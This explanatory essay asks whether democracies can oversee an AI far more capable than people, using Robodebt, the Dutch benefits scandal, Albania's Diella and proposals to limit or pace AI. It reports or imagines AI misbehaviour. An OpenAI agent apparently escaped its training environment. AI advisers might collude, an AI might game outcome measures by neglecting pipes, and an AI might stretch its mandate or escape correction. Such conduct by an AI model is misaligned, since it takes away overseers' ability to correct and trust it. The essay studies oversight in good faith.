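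## Can people hold to account an authority far more capable than they are?

Human review protects people only if the reviewers can tell good work from bad. Reviewers often know less than the people they review, but democracies have found ways to cope. They let central banks set interest rates, courts strike down laws and regulators approve medicines, although few voters or legislators could do any of these jobs themselves.

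### How a parliament controls a central bank

Political scientists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Principals delegate because agents usually know more than they do, but that advantage also lets agents be careless or pursue their own aims unnoticed. The principal therefore has to be able to monitor the agent, judge its results, and take the power back.

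Suppose an agent would gain $g$ by ignoring its instructions and lose $L$ if caught, and the chance of being caught is $p$. Obeying is then in the agent's interest if

$$pL > g$$

An official who would gain 10 by disobeying and lose 100 if caught will obey if the chance of being caught is above 10%. If the official's overseers understood so little that the chance fell to 1%, the loss would have to be more than 1,000 to deter disobedience.

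Britain made the Bank of England independent in 1998, partly because governments are tempted to cut interest rates before an election when the resulting inflation won't appear until afterwards. The government sets the target, currently 2% inflation, and a committee of nine sets interest rates to meet it. The Bank publishes the committee's minutes and votes. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the chancellor, Britain's finance minister. Members of Parliament question the committee in public, and the chancellor appoints four of its members directly. The Treasury can also give the Bank orders in extreme circumstances.

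In October 2022 UK inflation reached 11.1%. People with no training in economics could see that the Bank of England had missed its target, and the Bank could not hide the miss because the separate Office for National Statistics measures inflation. It was harder to tell how much of the miss was the Bank's fault, since the war in Ukraine had raised gas prices, but many economists outside the Bank could judge that. The Bank asked one of them, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He reported in 2024 that some of its software was seriously out of date.

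Legislators can oversee an agency without watching it constantly. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for citizens, journalists or companies to complain. Fire alarms take much less of legislators' time and effort, but they work only if someone recognises the problem and someone responds.

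### Robodebt

In Australia, people warned about automated welfare debts for years before the government responded. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015 and looked for people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

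Averaging went wrong for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. They would then have to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 such cases a year, and automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week.

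The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay A$475 million more. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, called it "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

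The averaging calculation was so simple that anyone could have done it on paper. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using it would be unlawful unless Parliament changed the law. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so the rulings helped hardly anyone except the people who had brought the cases. The scheme kept using averaging until a test case reached the Federal Court in November 2019.

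### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of small mistakes in their claims for childcare benefit. A parent who could not prove they had paid their €500 share of the costs might have to repay an entire €10,000 benefit. From 2013 the authority used an algorithm to score claims for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official examined the highest-scoring claims but was not told why they had scored so high.

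A Dutch parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

The rule that made parents repay everything came from officials' reading of the law, not from the algorithm. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted that reading until October 2019, when it decided that the law had allowed officials to be more lenient all along. Some of the worst cases began when a team of human investigators suspected one childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of hundreds of its clients.

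### Diella

Albania's "Diella" began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's public services website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the world's first AI minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". In February, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was still a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. Anila Bisha, an actor who had licensed her face and voice for the chatbot, was suing the government for also using them for the minister.

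The agency that developed Diella is also under investigation. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. By August they had charged the director and deputy director but had indicted no one, and more than €40 million in assets had been ordered seized. The contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The government says people will be able to audit Diella's decisions, but as of August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

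Albania's latest plans give AI a smaller role than Rama first suggested. In November he presented a new centralised purchasing system and said that technology would support every step while people made the decisions (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported on 17 November that a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella. But 24 Orë's *Rama* reports that he wants procurement to run entirely through AI. The starting date is also unclear. The economy minister's target is the autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, while Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports that AI will come into use this autumn.

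### Who was at fault?

None of these governments relied on a superior AI. Robodebt's software correctly carried out a calculation that the law did not allow, so the fault lay with the ministers and officials who chose the method and kept using it. In 2024 Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current or former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The Dutch algorithm was discriminatory, but officials and judges probably did more damage by reading the law harshly. Diella has made no known decision that anyone could blame it for.

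Automation let officials repeat a mistake far more often. At its peak, Robodebt handled as many cases in a week as officials had once handled in a year. Officials can also use software as an excuse for treating people badly. The Stimson Center describes a Florida police force whose officers kept visiting residents whom software had flagged as likely offenders. A former officer said the policy was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". A lawsuit ended the policing scheme in 2024.

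Plenty of people understood Robodebt, which shows that understanding a system is not enough to hold it to account. But once judges and investigators looked properly at the Australian and Dutch systems, they could work out what had gone wrong because they could follow the calculations and read the officials' emails. They might not be able to do this with a far more capable AI.

### Seventy-two seconds

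The usual answer to mistakes like these is to have a person check each decision. If an AI prepares 400 decisions a day, an official who works eight hours without a break has 72 seconds for each, which might be enough to read a one-page summary. With 4,000 decisions, the official has about 7 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the applicant's name and sign.

The Stimson Center wants US law to require an identifiable person to review every life-altering decision made by AI and document the reasons for approving or rejecting it. If each review took 15 minutes, one official could review 32 decisions a day, and a department would need 125 officials to review 4,000 a day. It could afford to review prison sentences this way, but perhaps not parking permits. A department with too few officials would be tempted to let the AI write the reasons as well.

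Reviewers could instead check a random sample properly. If a share $e$ of the decisions are wrong, and a reviewer always recognises a wrong one, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ decisions is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

Suppose one official checks 32 of the 4,000 decisions each day. If 10% of them are wrong, the official has a 97% chance of finding a mistake on the first day. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 27%, but it rises to 80% over a five-day week. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a system is faulty, but it does very little for the people the system has wronged. At an error rate of 1%, 40 decisions a day are wrong, and the official will find about one every three days. The rest of the people affected need a way to appeal, and the department has to look for a pattern in the appeals, which Australia's did not do.

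The AI could also choose which decisions a person should see. That would save a lot of time if it could identify the decisions it was likely to get wrong, but people would never see the mistakes it was confident about. It may also flag more cases than people can read, as already happens at Anthropic.

If officials lacked the time to check an AI's decisions, governments could hire more officials. Hiring would help much less if no official could tell whether a decision was right, even after studying it for a month.

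### Rost's six tests

Rost, whose paper appeared in April 2026, set out to find which parts of ordinary government depend on overseers being able to make that judgement. The paper proposes six tests for any plan to let an AI govern and first tries them on institutions that people already know:

| Test | Question | Existing example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to rule? | COMPAS, the program that US judges consult in sentencing | Partial failure, because a trade secret hid how it worked and the court only required warnings |
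| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Largely passes |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Worked at first, but emergency powers tend to expand |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Many formal checks, but too little political opposition |
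| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Weak, because the objections are not binding |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation since 2008 | More safeguards than before, but limited reform |

The Roman dictatorship shows how much a check on power can depend on the people around whoever holds it. The Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, won the war in 16 days and resigned. His society expected him to resign and could have made his life difficult if he had refused.

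The European example shows how a check can look stronger than it is. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object to a proposed EU law within eight weeks, the Commission has to review it but may then go ahead anyway. Twelve parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012. The Commission did not accept their objection, but it withdrew the proposal because, it said, member governments didn't support it.

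Rost then imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution but with limited powers. A constitution confines it to one job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, and lower levels of government keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the AI and must regularly renew its mandate. The AI also at least tries to do its job. These assumptions are generous because they exclude both a hostile AI and one with unlimited power.

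The AI still fails four tests for reasons that would apply however engineers built it. For example, it fails on legitimacy because citizens could not follow its reasons, and on non-domination because they could not control it in practice. It also fails on resilience because a government that relied on a single AI would be in serious trouble if that AI broke down.

It fails on subsidiarity because its powers would tend to grow. Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislators might see how well it did its first job and vote to give it more. It might go beyond its mandate in a crisis, and people would probably approve afterwards if it had helped. Or it might be hard to say where its job ended. For example, an AI in charge of a river could reasonably ask for a say over farming, then housing. Each step might be sensible and democratic, like most of the steps in the hypothetical town.

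Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of the four failures. Several AIs could check one another, which would help with resilience, and independent courts could keep an AI within its mandate. Fixing the failures of legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory, because theorists never had to consider rulers whose reasoning the ruled could not follow.

Whether people can hold a far more capable AI to account and correct it depends more on technical progress. Researchers are developing ways to inspect AI models and to have weaker models supervise stronger ones, but these are only partly reliable so far. If an AI could escape correction, people could correct it only if it were willing. Rost leaves open the possibility that a very capable AI would decide for itself that accepting correction was the best way to govern among people.

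### Checks that fail together

Rost's most original claim is that a far more capable AI would weaken legitimacy, accountability and non-domination at once, because all three checks require overseers who can assess the AI for themselves. People have to understand the AI's reasons to accept them, evaluate its performance to hold it accountable, and recognise a bad decision to contest it. By contrast, a central bank that explains its reasoning badly may still have to answer to a parliament that can replace its governor, so one weak check does not ruin the others.

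Whether checks on an authority fail independently could make a large difference to how many abuses they miss. Suppose a government has three checks on an agency, and each misses 1 serious abuse in 5. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 1 abuse in 125. If they always fail in the same cases, all three will miss 1 in 5.

Checks on an authority can fail together even when the people doing the checking are as capable as those they check. In the Netherlands, tax officials and the highest administrative court were able to understand the law, but they held to the same harsh reading of it for years because they shared an assumption about fraud. This weakens the contrast Rost draws between existing institutions and rule by AI. However, the Dutch could still find the mistake when they looked for it, which would be impossible for people who had lost the ability to assess their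 government.

A more serious problem is that part of the conclusion is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" only when the usual checks no longer work. A related objection is that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject rule by AI. Rost replies that these tests give varied results for existing institutions. This reply shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that the gap between people and a superintelligence would be radical in every field, as the argument requires.

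### Judging the results

Rost thinks the theories behind the tests all assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in roughly the same way. But people often hold others to account without following their thinking. Members of Parliament did not have to understand the Bank of England's forecasting model to see that inflation was 11.1%. Similarly, a town could have an AI keep leaks below a certain level, pay someone else to measure them, and cancel the contract if there were too many.

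Judging an authority by its results works when the results appear soon, somebody independent can measure them, and they capture what people care about. Rost doubts that the last condition would hold for long. A very capable AI might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still reflected what it was meant to. Suppose a town judged its AI by water bills and complaints. The AI could keep both low for 20 years by never replacing the old pipes. If the town still had an engineer, the engineer would notice this, but might miss a subtler trick.

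People also find it hard to tell who is responsible for a result. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish governments for events beyond their control. They found that President Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey's beach towns in 1916 after a series of shark attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the evidence in 2018 and doubted that the sharks had made any difference, but the problem doesn't depend on this example. Responsibility would be even harder to judge if an AI governed a whole country, because the AI would affect so much at once.

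### Asking another AI

People who cannot judge an AI themselves might ask another AI to do it. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that AI could be an excellent watchdog over governments. Officials could not hide wrongdoing from the AI by producing too many documents for people to read. The AI could also read secret files that human outsiders may not see, because its memory could be erased afterwards. The essay says oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens should have strong AI for this purpose, and warns that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt.

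This is a promising answer to Rost, because it means the ability to oversee an AI need not be limited by the abilities of any human brain. A parliament with a good AI adviser might find faults in a plan that none of its members could have found alone. Courts already do something similar when each side calls an expert witness and a non-expert judge must decide between them.

The essay's argument assumes that the watchdog and the AI it watches are not colluding. The author thinks this is true of current models, which may misunderstand an instruction or cut corners but mostly don't pursue secret goals. If that changed, adding more watchdogs would not help, since they could all collude. Honest advisers with similar training could also miss the same faults.

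People would also have to decide which adviser to believe. Suppose one AI tells the water board that a plan will ruin the reservoir in 30 years, and another says that it won't. If they disagree about how fast the water level is falling, the board can send someone to measure it. But if they disagree about a calculation that no person can follow, the board can only go by how reliable each adviser has been before. It could test them on old plans with known faults, but that would only test them on faults that people had been able to find.

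Overseers therefore don't need to think like the AI, as long as they can reliably find out when it has done badly. If the AI repairs pipes or forecasts demand, they can probably find out from measured results and independent advisers, even if it is far better at the job than anyone alive. If the AI has general charge of a country, they would have no short list of results to measure and no similar country to compare with their own, so Rost's pessimism is much harder to answer.

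## How might people use superior AI and still govern themselves?

People who want AI's help without being governed by it can try to limit how capable it becomes, how fast it improves, or what it decides. They can also use it to make voters and legislators better at governing. Most of these ideas predate the dispute over handover, but the dispute led AI companies to make more specific proposals. OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic each published one on 30 November 2026.

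### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

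To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a text has $N$ words, and the model gave the word that actually came in position $i$ a probability of $p_i$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct word a 1 in 8 chance would score 8, and a better model that gave each a 1 in 4 chance would score 4.

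Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a reasonable way to compare two models on text neither has seen, but a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next token worse than even small models of the time, even though those models were not superintelligent. A limit on perplexity also wouldn't restrict how many copies of a model a company could run, because running more copies doesn't change the model's perplexity. OpenAI, for example, used about 10,000 agents to solve Navier–Stokes.

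Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought OpenAI's two principles were a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a limit that loosens only when safety improves is still a limit. But without a number and an enforcer, each company can decide for itself that it is below the limit.

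An enforced limit could keep the gap between people and AI "bounded", in Rost's terms, so that legislatures, courts and auditors could still judge what AI did. This would protect people's authority and their ability to oversee AI, but it would do much less for their practical skills or their confidence. The hypothetical water board lost its engineers and its faith in its own objections by relying on a system that only had to plan better than four engineers.

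Competition would strain the limit immediately, because a company could gain by passing it while its rivals waited. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped developing its strongest models after one of its agents had escaped from its training environment. According to Constantin, the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". If nobody inspects or punishes companies, the only penalty for passing the limit is a worse reputation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to accept this. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki thinks that OpenAI will hold back on its own if it has to, but that enforcing safety standards will take broader measures, including international coordination.

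The White House has so far settled for promises from AI companies. In September, six of them signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

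### Pacing AI by law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law for companies that build the most advanced models. The companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training such a model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, as some bank supervisors do at banks. The government could stop a company from training or using a model whose abilities had grown without matching gains in safety and security.

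The most original part of Amodei's proposal would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without any human involvement or understanding.

The wait would cause a longer delay as AI sped up research. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old model's help, and the new model doubles the pace. Without a wait, the company would need 90 days. With a 75-day wait, it would work at the old pace for 75 days and at the new pace for another 52.5, for a total of 127.5 days, or about 40% longer. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the company would need 18 days without the wait and 85.5 with it, nearly five times as long.

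In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect on AI development as a whole, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

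Two months is very little time for a legislature. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The more important part of Amodei's plan may be that an agency could lengthen the wait substantially, which would give a public body the legal power to hold back a new system before anyone depended on it. That would protect people's authority, but it would protect their ability only if they used the time, for example to train regulators. It might also help confidence a little, since a government that had once made an AI company wait would know it had that power.

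Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the postponed training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

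A law would bind all American companies, so a cautious company would no longer fall behind its domestic rivals, but it would not bind China. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, so a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead. Amodei's plan could probably survive competition between countries, but mainly because it requires so little. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would be feasible for the United States only with an agreement with China.

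Some critics object to who is making the proposal. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November plan partly answers this by giving the government power to block models. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the new law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points, but argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to raise its safety standards also speeds up the race to superintelligence.

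### Not building superintelligence

A more drastic option is not to build superintelligence, at least until people know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone can use to train a model and bans research towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips, which very few companies can make. People could keep using the AI they already have.

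Lifland would first pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

This option would protect human sovereignty more securely than a limit that companies hope to loosen. It would do little for people's skills, since they could still become dependent on today's AI. But it could greatly increase their confidence in self-government, because a public that had decided not to build something and upheld that decision would have good evidence against the "silent consensus" that handover is inevitable.

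Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would miss out on great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. This is a strong argument against stopping all AI research, but a weaker one against banning only superintelligence, because narrower systems can already help design proteins and might help find many of the same cures, though nobody knows how many.

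The argument about rival states depends on whether a country could cheat unnoticed. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so many chips and so much electricity. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research, but inspectors would then have to watch what scientists work on as well as what they buy. Some people would regard that as a serious loss of freedom in itself.

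### Delegation that people can take back

Even with strict limits on new AI, towns and ministries would still have to decide how much to leave to the systems they have. The water board kept the right to take its decisions back but could no longer use it. Tran's review of "collective learning capacity", which is about how institutions learn from mistakes and act on what they learn, proposes five conditions for staying able to change course. They are easy to apply to the town:

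| Tran's condition | What the town could have done |
|---|---|
| Recognise and retain knowledge | Keep two engineers and its own map of the pipes |
| Pass knowledge between institutions | Share records of the system's failures with other towns |
| Protect challenges that could change a decision | Give each district the right to an independent review |
| Give someone the authority to correct mistakes | Appoint an officer who can suspend a plan within a day |
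| Preserve feasible alternatives | Keep its data in a format that other suppliers can use |

The board could also have delegated to the system for two years at a time, with the old arrangement returning unless its members voted to continue. This would have reversed the default it adopted in the third year, when the system's plans took effect unless four members objected. But expiry dates aren't enough by themselves. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 new surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

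A trial period is more useful if people practise ending it. The town could run its water network without the AI for one week each quarter, including a week in a dry summer. Reviewing the AI's plans would not be enough practice, because people learn to judge difficult plans partly by making some themselves, and they tend to give machines the most difficult and expensive decisions first. People may not notice that engineers have lost this skill, because an engineer can comment sensibly on a plan without being able to draw one up.

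These drills would be hardest to defend when the AI was doing well. Suppose it saves the town £2 million a year compared with the engineers' own plans. Going without it for four weeks would cost about £154,000, and two engineers might cost another £150,000, so the town would give up about 15% of the savings. A new treasurer could easily see this as waste.

Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports their critical work. Because the rule covers all of them, none loses business by obeying it. Governments could apply the same rule to their own services.

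Reversible delegation can protect authority, ability and confidence together, since each successful drill shows people that they can still do the work. A water board could keep it up fairly easily because it has no competitors, and so could companies in an industry where one regulator covers them all. An army would find it much harder, because it might lose a war to an enemy whose machines didn't wait for people.

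It also works only while the AI can't resist. A superintelligence in charge of a country would give decisions back only if it chose to. It might well do so, for example after an emergency or if it concluded that people should make their own choices. But people would then need working parliaments, courts and ministries to make those decisions, so even supporters of handover have a good reason to keep these institutions.

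### AI for citizens and legislatures

Andrew Hall, the political economist behind Free Systems, is interested in using AI to make people better at governing. His "political superintelligence" would consist of tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see the facts, understand trade-offs and contest power, but it would not settle political questions for them.

The simplest of these tools would provide information. Hall cites a study by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that where newspapers covered representatives more closely, Americans knew more about them and relied less on party labels when voting, and the representatives worked harder. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about AI and democracy, point to an AI tool that could have a similar effect. The Californian news organisation CalMatters collects state legislators' public statements, votes and donations,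 and uses AI to alert journalists to possible stories, though the journalists still decide what to investigate.

Hall also imagines giving every citizen an AI delegate that could watch council meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner, comment on proposed rules and claim benefits. But in Hall's own experiments, AI agents given repetitive, grinding work more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. Hall doesn't think the agents were really rebelling, but a delegate whose stated values shift in this way might stop representing its owner.

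Ownership is a harder problem because a citizen might ask a delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it, and that company could change the delegate's behavior at any time. Hall wants companies to have something like a trustee's duty to the user, with technology that would reveal any breach. Each company currently writes, interprets and enforces its own AI's principles, and can rewrite them. Hall suggests that companies, researchers, civil society and governments could negotiate binding rules at a kind of constitutional convention. Companies would have to give up power, and Hall admits that governments, customers and public opinion are all currently too weak to make them do so.

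Legislatures especially need better advice. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and since then has had fewer technical experts of its own to counter those of companies and government departments. AI could cheaply make up some of the difference. But it could also strengthen governments that no legislature controls. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates, whose partly elected council only advises on laws, announced that it would use AI to help write them.

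Some of the gains would also cancel out. Schneier and Sanders describe how Brazil's courts used AI to work through a huge backlog of cases while lawyers used it to file more. Similarly, a council that now reads 100 public comments on a plan might receive 10,000 written by citizens' AIs, and would need an AI to read them.

Tools like these could protect people's ability to judge their rulers, and probably their confidence as well. They don't slow anyone down, so competition gives companies and states little reason to abandon them. But they do nothing to stop AI from becoming too powerful for people to control.

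### If everyone follows the advice

About half of the participants in the ninth Global Dialogues round wanted AI to help them understand community decisions but wanted to make those decisions themselves. They might still do whatever the AI recommended. Their self-government would then depend largely on whether the advice would change if they wanted something different.

Suppose 1,000 residents of the town are choosing between a swimming pool and a park. An AI asks each of them what they care about and recommends the option that fits. They each follow its recommendation, and the pool wins by 550 votes to 450. The residents are still deciding, with the AI's help, because the result depends on what they care about. If 60 of the pool's supporters had cared more about having somewhere quiet to sit, the park would have won by 510 to 490.

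Now suppose the AI works out which option is best for the town and recommends the pool to everyone. The pool wins by 1,000 votes to none. It would still have won if 600 residents had started out preferring the park, so the AI has made the decision even though the town voted.

Unanimity isn't always a bad sign. If the AI finds that the main pump is about to fail, everyone should probably vote to replace it, just as most patients accept a clear diagnosis. Even personal advice has a weakness, because 1,000 private conversations with an AI could replace the residents' arguments with one another. Their votes would still produce a result, but it might not express a shared intention, which Lovett and Zuehl think joint authorship requires.

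An AI could ask people for their own view first and set out the best case for each option before recommending one, much as the hint-giving tutor made the Turkish pupils do some of the work. The town could also use AI advisers from several companies. It could check whether residents were still making up their own minds by holding a mock vote in which the AI argued for the pool to half of them and for the park to the other half. If nearly everyone voted as the AI suggested, the real votes would be weak evidence of what residents themselves thought.

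### Are the alternatives to handover stable?

Mowshowitz argued in December 2026 that if anyone builds superintelligence, every alternative to handover is worse or "severely unstable". He described AI companies' approach as "The Plan is No Plan", in which they talk about doing something democratic and hope that people and wiser AIs will work out the details later.

The arrangements might be unstable because whoever lets a superintelligence decide more will tend to get ahead, so everyone who has one must keep holding it back. If five companies or states each have one, and each independently has a 5% chance per year of abandoning the rules, the chance that all five keep to them for ten years is only about 8%. With a 1% chance per year, it is still only about 60%.

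But a ban on building superintelligence needs the same kind of restraint. If five rivals can't keep to a speed limit, it isn't obvious they would keep to a ban. Mowshowitz could answer that a ban is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell whether a minister or a machine made a decision. A ban would also leave more time to respond, since a country that broke it would still have to build the superintelligence. These are good reasons to think a ban would be more stable, but they don't show that every alternative must fail, since inspectors who could enforce a ban could probably enforce a slower pace too.

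Barak's plan for keeping people in charge lacked a way to cap the speed of progress. Amodei's waiting period might provide one. A government could apply it without measuring intelligence, and could start at 60 days and extend it. By Lifland's estimate, a 60-day wait would be far too weak, but that is a reason to lengthen it.

The objection also matters less for AI that is superior only at particular jobs. A town can keep two engineers and practise running its own pumps without an agreement with China. Those precautions wouldn't protect it from an uncontrolled superintelligence, but they would prevent most of what went wrong in the hypothetical town.

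Restraint can also last longer than people expect. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later there are nine. States limited the spread through treaties, inspections, threats and promises of protection, though there were several narrow escapes. But it may be harder to persuade companies and governments to hold back on AI, because companies can make money selling it to the public, which they couldn't do with nuclear weapons.
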